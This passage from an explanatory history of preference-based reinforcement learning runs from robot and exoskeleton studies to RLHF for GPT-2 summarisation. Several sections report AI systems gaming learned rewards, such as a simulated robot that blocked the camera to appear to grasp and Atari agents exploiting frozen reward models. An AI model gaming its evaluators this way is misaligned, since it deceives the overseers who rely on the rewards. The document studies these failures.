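| 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | Clip 2 |

If the person picks clip 2, the top three candidates are wrong and three remain. A good next question would divide those three. For example, it could compare a clip with 9 for speed and 3 for the gap to one with 2 for speed and 6 for the gap. The candidate with a weight of 0.4 on speed scores the first clip higher, and the other two score the second higher. A poor question would show one car that is both faster and further back than the other. All the candidates would give the same answer, so the question would take up the person's time and the program would learn nothing.

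A question with two possible answers cannot guarantee to rule out more than half of the candidates. If every question ruled out half, ten answers would leave about a thousandth of them. The real method works with a continuous range of weights, so it measures the volume of the set that an answer removes instead of counting candidates. It also treats some reward functions as more likely than others, so an answer can make a candidate less likely without excluding it.

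In the driving tests, this method found the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not generate new ones. When Sadigh and colleagues then tried it with people, it learned similar reward functions for the participants, possibly because the features were too coarse to distinguish their tastes.

Finding a good question also takes computing time, during which the person waits. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose questions in batches to keep the waiting time and the number of questions low. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, still called preference-based learning "very inefficient" for robots, because it tries to learn a complicated function from answers with only two options, so they combined it with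 demonstrations.

### Walking in an exoskeleton

A lower-body exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. Engineers can measure how much energy a wearer uses to walk, but only the wearer can judge whether the exoskeleton is comfortable. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues asked people wearing the Atalante exoskeleton which of two gaits they preferred. Wearers could also suggest an improvement. The researchers report that their algorithm consistently found the settings that wearers liked.

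It adjusted only a few settings of the gait, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added setting. Six settings, such as step length, with ten possible values each would make a million gaits, far too many for anyone to try. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) searched along one line through the space of gaits at a time, which in this example could mean considering ten gaits at a time instead of a million.

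People's preferences also matched some objective measures of how dynamic the walking was, although individual wearers differed. An engineer could therefore write a formula for part of what wearers want, but only after the comparisons had shown which measures mattered.

The same approach has since spread to other walking machines. *POLAR* (2022) describes using it on a two-legged robot and a powered prosthesis, whose gaits engineers would otherwise have tuned by hand. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) continues the research on exoskeletons.

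### The cost of watching whole runs

When a person compares whole runs, the time needed depends mostly on the robot. Suppose a run and its reset take two minutes. If the person compares each new run with the best earlier one, 100 comparisons require 101 runs, or about three hours and 20 minutes. If the robot had to perform both runs every time, they would take six hours and 40 minutes. Akrour and colleagues used the best earlier run for this reason, although the judge then has to compare the current run with a memory of the earlier one.

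They thought a usable method should need no more than a few dozen judgements. At two minutes per run, 30 comparisons take about an hour, which is a reasonable session for one person.

This counts only the runs that the person watches. The French group's method from 2011 used 70 unwatched practice runs for every question. On a physical robot at two minutes each, the practice for 100 questions would take more than nine days without a break, and someone would have to reset the robot 7,000 times. The later trials avoided this in different ways:

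| Robot | Judgements | How it found better behaviour | What the researchers chose to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-puck | About 5 | Calculation from a table supplied in advance | 16 states, from the camera image |
| Nao | 10 or 24 | Calculation from a table estimated from 1,000 random steps | 13 or 20 states |
| Baxter | About 5 per task | Planning software | Features of the path and of nearby objects |
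| Five-fingered hand | 6, 12 and 27 | 150 physical grasps per trial | Forces at the fingertips |

Only the robot hand learned by physical trial and error. At two minutes per grasp, 150 grasps would take five hours, though the person graded at most 27 of them. The e-puck and the Nao learned by calculation, which required a model that predicted the effects of their actions. The French group had originally turned to preferences for robots that lacked such a model.

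The tables are also the reason the researchers kept the number of states so low. The e-puck's camera image has 2,028 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be light or dark, there would be 2²⁰²⁸ possible images, too many for any table to cover. The researchers had to decide in advance which few facts about the image mattered, and the robot could learn preferences only about those.

Except for the hand, these robots used scores that were weighted sums of features. Such a sum cannot express a preference that depends on a combination of facts, such as keeping heavy things away from fragile ones, unless someone adds a feature for the combination. Jain and colleagues did this for pairs of object properties. Their example had six properties (heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic) and four measurements for each pair, which required 144 weights. They also assumed that the robot already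 knew each object's properties. The Gaussian process used for the hand could learn more complicated relationships, but its inputs were only a few forces.

These trials support the roboticists' claim that some goals are hard to write down. Hand-written rules did worse than people's judgements at the checkout, a formula for grasping did not account for which way up the box was, and nobody had a formula for comfort. People could also teach a robot in minutes, as long as the task was small and the researchers had already described it well.

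A deep neural network can learn its own features from raw images or measurements, but Akrour later estimated that such methods need 500 comparisons. If each comparison required a whole two-minute run, that would take nearly 17 hours. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have taken 30 hours at that rate. It took less than an hour with short clips and a robot that nobody had to reset.

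## Second explanation: simulated control was where the method could run and be checked

People have to reset physical robots, but a program can restart a simulated robot or an old arcade game automatically and run it much faster than real time. By the mid-2010s, reinforcement learning worked well on such tasks. Most of them also came with a score, which researchers could hide from the agent during training and use afterwards to see how much it had learned. On this view, learning from human feedback developed in simulated control because researchers could run the method there and tell whether it worked.

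Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF's optimisation methods to control theory, where success has a clear meaning, such as using the least energy, and note that early work concentrated on control problems. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues explain that they chose Atari games because the games are hard enough to benefit from neural networks, and because the score allows objective measurement and quick experiments with simulated answers. Neither group was explaining why language models came later, so applying their points to that question is an inference.

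### Two ways to read a grade

TAMER, the 2009 system in which a person grades an agent while it acts, already relied on a score hidden from the agent. Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris and nineteen train a simulated car to reach the top of a hill. They told the trainers to get the agent the highest score possible, but the agent learned only from the trainers' key presses.

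When a grade differs from the program's prediction, the program corrects itself by a fraction of the difference. If the trainer presses no key, the program changes nothing, because they may have stopped paying attention. The car chooses an action about every 0.15 seconds, faster than anyone can react, so Knox and Stone assumed that a key press referred to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier and divided the credit accordingly. An action that lasted from 0.3 to 0.15 seconds before the key press overlaps that 0.4-second window by 0.1 seconds, so it receives a quarter of the credit. The two actions before it receive three eighths each.

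The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average in their third game. By then, the four other programs in the comparison, which learned from the score, had cleared five at most. After thousands of games, some of these programs did far better than the Tetris agents, and one cleared more than 586,000 lines. Most of the human trainers had stopped grading by the end of the fifth game because they thought their agent could not improve further.

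TAMER treats a trainer's grade as a direct label on an action. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which adds up future rewards, it doesn't add up future grades, because the trainer has presumably already considered the consequences. It also assumes that the grade depends on the action and the situation but not on how the agent usually behaves.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this last assumption on people recruited online. Each participant trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and graded every step from −50 to 50. The dog followed a script. On its first two walks, it either went through the green squares, took a needlessly long way round them, or took the best route. On the third walk, every dog went the long way round. Participants gave the first step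 of that third walk an average grade of 9.8 if their dog had previously crossed the green squares, −18.3 if it had gone the long way both times, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

These grades make sense if people judge an action against the dog's usual behaviour. Reinforcement learning already had a name for this quantity, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then acts as usual, and V is the return it can expect if it acts as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the dog almost always picks the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1, and the trainer will praise the dog for taking it. Once the dog almost always picks the best one, the middle action has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1, and the trainer will scold the dog for taking it. TAMER would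 treat the praise and the scolding as contradictory labels for the same action and settle on something in between.

MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH algorithm uses each grade to change the policy directly. A positive grade makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and the policy stays the same if the trainer gives no grade. That suits trainers who stop praising good behaviour once it has become routine, because it then no longer has an advantage over what the policy usually does. The researchers report that their robot could unlearn a behaviour under TAMER, which does not account for this drop in praise.

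That robot was a physical TurtleBot, which learned five behaviours while choosing an action every 33 milliseconds. So people could teach agents without a simulator. But COACH learns only while someone is grading, so the agent has to be able to learn the task in a short session. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to agents that learned Minecraft tasks from the screen image within 10 to 15 minutes. To keep the sessions short, they first trained the image-processing part of the network without any grades. Christiano and colleagues considered COACH's approach infeasible for Atari games, where an agent may need thousands of hours of experience.

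### Short clips and simulated answers

The French group's judges had to rank whole runs. In 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, proposed that judges compare short clips instead. In most tasks the clips were ten or twenty steps long. Both clips began in the same state, for example with the car halfway up the hill at a certain speed. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, which can put the car anywhere.

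Wilson and colleagues assumed that the judge had a target policy in mind and would prefer the clip closer to what that policy would have done. Their program estimated which policies were likely to be the target, without using a reward model, and updated these estimates after each answer. To choose a question, it drew two of the more likely policies, ran both from the same starting state, and had the judge compare the resulting clips if they differed enough. A slower version estimated how much each possible question would change the estimates and picked the one expected to change them most.

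On the mountain car, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 chosen by the slower version. On the acrobot, the two-jointed pendulum, 25 random questions were enough. Choosing questions carefully hardly helped there or in balancing a bicycle.

A program, not a person, answered all of these questions. It had a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand, and it compared clips in exactly the way the learning program modeled human judgment. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people judge that way. Christiano and colleagues thought it unclear whether the method would work with real human feedback or on complex tasks.

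### Three processes running at once

Christiano and colleagues combined the French group's learned score with short clips like those of Wilson and colleagues, and used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. They dropped the requirement that both clips start from the same state, because a randomly chosen state in a complicated simulation is unlikely to be one the agent could reach. Since the clips could start differently, a person might have to compare a robot that was already falling with one that was upright. The instructions told the judges to consider only what happened in the clip, not how the agent got there.

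Training consists of three processes:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from the reward model.
2. A program takes pairs of clips from these runs and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, declares a tie or declines to compare them.
3. Another program fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The agent keeps practising while the person thinks. For the backflip, a person worked for less than an hour while the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Arumugam and colleagues point out that the method needs millions of steps for some tasks, even with only hundreds or thousands of human answers. It therefore depends on simulators much more than TAMER or COACH do.

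Christiano and colleagues used standard reinforcement learning algorithms, one for the games and another for the robots, with settings that had already worked for ordinary scores. They adjusted only the bonus that encourages the robots to try varied actions, because the reward model keeps changing during training and the agent has to keep exploring. One reviewer described the paper as an extension of earlier methods without any major difficulties, and another found the contribution rather incremental. Both criticisms fit this explanation. Much of the method existed by 2012, but it had lacked reinforcement learning that could handle larger simulations.

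The reward model learns by minimising a loss, which is the total penalty for its predictions:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P(first preferred) + μ₂ ln P(second preferred)]

The sum covers every recorded comparison, and P comes from the Bradley-Terry rule. μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the person picked the first clip, 0 and 1 if they picked the second, and ½ and ½ for a tie. With the earlier example's totals of 3 and 2, the penalty for a tie is ½ × 0.31 + ½ × 1.31 = 0.81. This penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the totals are equal, so minimizing it moves the two totals closer together.

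The assumption that people answer at random one time in ten changes P before it enters the loss. Ibarz and colleagues, who used the same assumption, write it as

P(with errors) = 0.9 × P + 0.05

because a random answer favours each clip half the time. This barely changes a close call, where 0.73 becomes about 0.71, but it matters more for obvious choices. If the totals differ by 10, the Bradley-Terry rule gives the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and a person who presses the wrong key causes a penalty of 10. With the correction, the chance never falls below 0.05 and the penalty never exceeds 3, so one slip has much less influence on the model.

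Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models. Each learned from a different random sample of the comparisons, in which some appeared more than once and others not at all. The researchers held out about 37 per cent of each model's data to test whether the model was memorising the rest. The program put the three models' outputs on the same scale and averaged them to get the reward.

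The ensemble also helped choose the questions. For every pair of clips it showed, the program considered about ten candidates and picked those on which the three models' predictions varied most. If the models put the chance that a person prefers the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is about 0.11 and the program is likely to show the pair. If all three put it at 0.5, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair, although none of the models can predict the answer. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. They would have preferred to ask the question with the highest expected value, as in APRIL, but left that to future work.

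For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from clips of an untrained policy. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually during training, and had halved after two million frames.

### Results on robots and games

To make the hidden score a fair test, the researchers had to keep information about it from the agent. In the games, they covered the part of the screen that shows the score. In the robot simulations, a run normally ends when the robot falls over, and the agent can learn from this that falling matters. The researchers removed this rule, so the agent had to learn a penalty for falling instead.

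The robotics tests consisted of eight simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged body called Ant run to the right and keeping a pendulum upright. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true score. Human answers were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones, and in the worst case about half as efficient. On Ant, human answers were clearly better because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true score also included a hand-written bonus for this, but it was less useful. Each human result comes from a single run, and for two of the eight tasks the judge was one of the researchers.

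Contractors took three to five seconds per answer. At four seconds, 700 answers take 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes.

The seven Atari games were harder, and Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on only 3,300 simulated answers came close to those trained on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved substantially but never matched the agents trained on the true score. On most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated answers. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human answers did better than those trained on the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns a point, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

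In Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent that learned from people never got past the first level. The researchers suspected this was because short clips of the game were confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say that the method did not work at all in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout.

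Human feedback was cheap by then. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25 and that 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing human time further would bring little benefit.

Besides the backflip, the researchers taught two other behaviours that had no score: a two-legged robot running on one leg, with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car keeping level with the other cars, with about 1,300. They again did the judging themselves, and the evidence of success for all three is a set of videos. According to the paper, it was unclear how to write a reward for such behaviours, but OpenAI published a hand-written one for the backflip that worked. It took two hours to write, about an hour more than the comparisons took, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

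The published figures vary for how much of the agents' behaviour people judged. Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1 per cent in the abstract on the conference website, but at less than 1 per cent in the preprint and the conference paper. The website abstract is probably an older draft, since Leike and colleagues also gave around 0.1 per cent in June 2017.

The larger figure fits the experiments better. In Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55 per cent. For the backflip, 900 pairs of clips, each clip lasting 1.5 seconds, total 45 minutes out of about 70 hours, or roughly 1 per cent.

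### The simulated judge as a measuring device

A simulated judge answers at once and costs nothing, so researchers can repeat an experiment as often as they like. Christiano and colleagues tested six altered versions of their method on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs of each version per task. At 700 answers per run, those 240 runs required 168,000 answers, which would take a person about 187 hours at four seconds each.

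In these tests, the reward model for the robots worked much better when it learned from comparisons than when it learned from the true total score of each clip, probably because the scores varied so much in size. In the games, neither approach was consistently better. Comparing clips taught the model more per question than comparing single frames. Very short clips saved little time because people needed a while to understand what they were looking at.

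A simulated judge also helps researchers find out why an agent has failed. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes: the reward model may not fit the judge's answers, the agent may not manage to earn the reward, the judge may make mistakes, or the judge may want something different from what the game rewards. A simulated judge removes the last two. With a human judge, a low score may only mean that the judge and the game's designers had different goals.

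It is not settled why robots trained on 1,400 simulated answers did slightly better than robots trained on the true score, even though the answers came from that same score. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gives credit earlier, to behaviour that usually leads to a high score. A reviewer of their paper was not satisfied, and expected simulated answers to do strictly worse than the full score. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that the difference might also come from the scale of the rewards or from the bonus for varied actions.

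### Where the method went wrong

Choosing questions by disagreement gave worse results on some tasks than choosing them at random. Ibarz and colleagues, who extended the method to nine Atari games, dropped this way of choosing after finding that it was no better than random choice and slowed training.

They also found that agents trained on people's answers did worse than agents trained on simulated ones in three games and better in only one. The contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of their answers. This did little harm in most games, but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze full of traps and points are rare. People caused a bigger problem by trying to help the agent along. In Pong and Breakout, they rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised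 deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. People also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, but the agent then got stuck repeating the same fruitless movements.

Agents also exploited the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward went up while the true score collapsed. When people kept giving feedback during training, they could mark the new tricks as bad, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation.

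The hidden score made this failure easy to see, because the researchers could plot the score next to the predicted reward. Without it, they would have had to notice the failure by watching. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, and the judges rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved the problem by adding lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

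In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. An agent that moves at random almost never does anything worth preferring in these games, so comparing its attempts gives very little information. Ibarz and colleagues therefore had the agent first imitate recordings of an expert player, then learn from comparisons. In most games this combination outperformed imitation alone, and it typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

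### What this leaves unexplained about text

These experiments explain why researchers who wanted machines to learn from human feedback used simulators, but not why they left out text, which a program can produce with even less computation than it needs to simulate a robot.

Text lacks a reliable hidden score, which made it less convenient for developing the method but did not rule it out. Lambert and colleagues write that notions of value are more complex or fundamentally vague in language than in control, and they see the move from control to language as the main risk of RLHF for language models. Without a score, researchers would have to pay people to judge the results as well as to train the model, and experiments like the 240 robot runs would be slow and expensive. But the backflip had no score either, and Christiano and colleagues judged it by watching the videos. They could have read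 the output of a text program in the same way.

Researchers also had ready-made reinforcement learning algorithms with a strong record in games, where an Atari agent picks one of at most 18 actions at each step. A program that writes has to choose among thousands of words each time, so researchers could not assume that the same algorithms and settings would work. That would explain a delay of some years. It also fits with the few early attempts at language, such as the 2012 paper on controlling dialogue and the 2016 paper on learning language games that Christiano and colleagues cite.

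A larger difference is where training starts. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the human comparisons were of random movement, which worked because one flailing robot may still be a little more upright than another. In Montezuma's Revenge, random movement was not enough, and the agent first had to imitate recordings of an expert playing. Random strings of words are probably closer to Montezuma's Revenge than to the robots, because a reader has little reason to prefer one to another. The equivalent starting point for text would be a model that had already learned from a large amount of human writing.

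## Third explanation: text had to wait for models that could already write

A comparison carries at most one bit of information. That may be enough to adjust something a machine can already do, but it is far too little to teach a language from scratch. On this view, researchers could apply the method to text only once they had models that wrote fluently.

Random text is a very bad starting point, as a rough calculation shows. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on human choices. GPT-2 picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,257. Suppose that ten of about 50,000 tokens would do at each position in a 20-token passage. A program that picks at random finds a suitable token once in 5,000 tries, so it gets all 20 right about once in 5,000²⁰ tries,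 or roughly 10⁷⁴. At a billion passages a second, that would take more than 10⁵⁷ years.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), at Facebook's AI laboratory, had made the same argument in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ possible sentences of 10 to 30 words. They concluded that learning to write from a random starting policy is extremely difficult.

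The calculation is too harsh in counting only perfect passages. As with the flailing robots, a judge could prefer the slightly better of two bad attempts, such as a passage in which two neighbouring words happened to fit together. But on the same assumptions, only about one random passage in 260 would contain even one such pair. A judge comparing two passages at a time would see such a pair about once every 130 comparisons, and choosing that passage would teach the machine about only those two words.

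The models learned from far less preference data than ordinary text. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons. At one bit each, these would take up about 8 kilobytes, as much as 1,300 words of plain text. Before that, the models had learned from 200 to 300 billion tokens of ordinary writing.

Researchers who trained text models on automatic scores, with no human judges, ran into the same problem. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained one network to write and another to estimate how good its choices were. If both start at random, the writing network produces nonsense that earns almost no reward, so the estimating network has little to learn from and can't help the writing network improve. They therefore trained the writing network on human examples first.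 In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) wrote that all the methods they had tested would fail if training started from scratch, because a model that picks words at random never produces a translation that earns any reward.

*Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch* (2021) does train a policy that starts with no knowledge of language. At each position, a pretrained model first removes most of the vocabulary, and the policy chooses from the remaining tokens. If only 20 tokens remained and ten were acceptable, a random choice would be right half the time, and a random 20-token passage would succeed about once in a million tries instead of once in 10⁷⁴. Much of the policy's fluency therefore still comes from pretraining.

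### From a robot to a text model

Training language models avoided some of the difficulties of training robots but added others. The table compares the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues with the language model of Ziegler and colleagues.

| | Simulated robot, 2017 | Language model, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random movement | GPT-2, pretrained on web text |
| One run | Many actions, with a simulator working out the effect of each | One prompt and one completion |
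| Reward | At every step | Once, for the whole completion |
| What a judge compares | Two clips that may start in different positions | Four completions of the same prompt |
| Reward model | A new network | The pretrained network with a new final layer |
| Main check on the policy | New comparisons during training | A penalty for drifting from the starting model, and new comparisons for summaries |

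A robot's action changes its position, so a simulator has to compute the new position before the robot can act again, while a language model needs no physics simulation. A prompt is the text the model receives, and a completion is what it writes next. Lambert points out that in standard RLHF the prompts come from a fixed collection, and the completion to one does not determine the next prompt. The whole completion therefore counts as one action, and researchers usually don't discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward only at the end, the first of 24 tokens would be credited with less than a tenth of that reward.

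Comparisons are also easier to set up for text, because two completions of one prompt always start from the same point, while clips from a complicated simulation may start from different states. Ziegler and colleagues showed four completions at a time so that the judge had to read the prompt only once for all four.

The single reward at the end makes learning harder, since it doesn't indicate which tokens were good. A policy that already writes fluent sentences has an easier job, because it only has to produce some of them more often.

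Pretraining also helps the reward model, which has to understand language to tell a cheerful sentence from a gloomy one. Ziegler and colleagues therefore built theirs from GPT-2 and added a final layer that turns the network's internal description of a text into one number. Researchers had prepared this kind of description by hand for the physical robots, but the pretrained network supplied it for text, so nobody had to list the features of a happy sentence.

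### What the training maximises

The policy learns to maximise the average of this quantity over prompts *x* and its own completions *y*:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the completion. In the second term, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy writes *y* after *x*, and ρ(y | x) is the probability that the starting model does. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

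If the starting model would write a certain completion once in a million times and the policy now writes it once in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 6.9. With β at 0.1, the completion loses 0.69 points. That is a substantial deduction, because Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward model to give the starting model's text an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A completion whose probability has not changed loses nothing. The average of the logarithm over the policy's completions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

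Ziegler and colleagues took this penalty from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. They used it to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model had learned to score. In the style tasks, the judges were there to assess style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they left it out of a test with a simulated judge, the model wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

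The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies the starting probability of each completion by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. For example, a starting model might have only two possible completions, a plain one with a score of 0 that it writes 90 per cent of the time and a cheerful one with a score of 1 that it writes 10 per cent of the time. If β is 0.5, the factor for the cheerful one is exp(2), or about 7.4. Its weight becomes 0.74 against 0.9 for the plain one, so the trained policy writes it 45 per cent of the time. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the policy writes almost nothing else.

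The formula gives the third explanation some mathematical support. A completion that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score, and in practice the policy can't learn from completions it never produces. If ρ wrote random tokens, the penalty would pull the policy towards random tokens, so the objective makes sense only when the starting model is worth staying close to.

### GPT-2 and the smart copiers

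Ziegler and colleagues gave four tasks to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). In the two style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt for 24 tokens, and people chose the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The other two tasks were to summarise news articles and to summarise Reddit posts.

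They first tried the style method with a simulated judge, as researchers had done with games. A program trained on Amazon reviews scored how positive each continuation was and always picked the highest-scoring one. After training on 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices, the language model did nearly as well as one trained directly on the scores.

Human judges needed to make far fewer choices. After training on 5,000 choices, each among four continuations, people preferred the trained model's text to plain GPT-2's in 88 per cent of cases for happiness and 86 per cent for description. Using four times as many choices brought no clear improvement. People also preferred the happiness model 77 per cent of the time to the one trained on the review program's score, so that score did not fully capture what people considered happy writing.

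The number of judgements is close to the 5,500 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for each Atari game. The judges read at most 20,000 continuations, while the reward model scored two million during training, so people saw about 1 per cent of the output, much as in the 2017 experiments. The amount of human effort had hardly changed, but the judges were now training a model that could already write English.

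Summaries were harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices per task, many of them while the model was training, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. The model was selective, usually skipping an opening such as "hello", so the researchers called the results "smart copiers".

The one advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, and the source supported every statement in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 6 out of 30 on both for plain GPT-2. The judges had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, so copying was the easiest way to please them.

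The judges preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. The researchers thought the human-written summaries captured the message better. Researchers and judges made the same choice among four options less than half the time, while two researchers agreed about 60 per cent of the time and random guesses would agree 25 per cent of the time. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the judges wanted to work quickly, and they could do so by picking whichever summary copied. The method faithfully reproduced the judges' preferences, including this preference for copying.

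While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to write what the judges would like least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, because a flipped reward also encourages the model to drift away from natural language. But the same error flipped the sign of the drift penalty, so the penalty still worked and the model went on writing natural text. Since the instructions told the judges to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

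Three of the researchers, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 paper. The new experiments kept its comparisons, reward model and use of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The team had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good judges used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

The Bradley-Terry rule extends to four options. The probability of choosing an option is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. If the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first option has a probability of 7.4 / 13.8, or about 0.53.

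Ziegler and colleagues said they had extended earlier work on learning rewards by adding pretrained models and the drift penalty, which is consistent with the third explanation. But they did not claim that pretraining was the reason language came after robots, and they did not try the method on an untrained model.

### Better judges, and a reward model pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues, an OpenAI team with several of the same members, concentrated on Reddit posts rather than news because copying the first few sentences of a news article already gives a good summary, while copying works badly on Reddit. Each post came with a summary by its own writer. The models resembled GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, and had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. The team first trained the models to imitate the Reddit summaries, so they could already summarise when they began learning from comparisons.

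The largest changes were in how the team worked with the judges. In 2019 the model had trained while the judges worked, so the team needed answers within about 30 minutes and often spotted a careless judge only after the model had learned from that judge's answers. Now the team sent out comparisons in large batches and trained the model between batches. Judges compared two summaries instead of four, and before they saw the post they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. The team trained the judges, answered their questions in a shared chat room and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. On one set of comparisons, judges agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

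People preferred summaries from the smaller model, which was trained on comparisons, to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which tend to win because they have room for more information. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time. That model also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

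The human-written summaries in this experiment were quick notes by people posting on Reddit, so beating them is a lower bar than beating a professional editor. The comparisons took the judges thousands of hours, and the researchers did not have the resources to test what the same effort would have achieved if people had written good summaries for the model to imitate. The experiment shows that comparisons can improve a fluent model a great deal, but not whether they were the most efficient way to do it.

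The team also tested how far they could optimise a policy against a fixed reward model. They trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker drift penalties and had people compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted that people would like them even better, but people liked them less, and eventually its predictions ran opposite to the judges' choices. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same thing in Atari games.

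A reward model trained on a narrow range of summaries has little basis for scoring very different ones. The larger reward model was also biased against shorter summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76 per cent of the time, but the model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time. A policy that exploits this bias will write longer summaries than readers want.

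### Training since then

The main parts of both experiments are still in use. In 2022 OpenAI used the same sequence of imitation, reward model and reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. Since 2023, many developers have used direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert thinks learning from preferences matters mainly for style and for qualities that are hard to measure.

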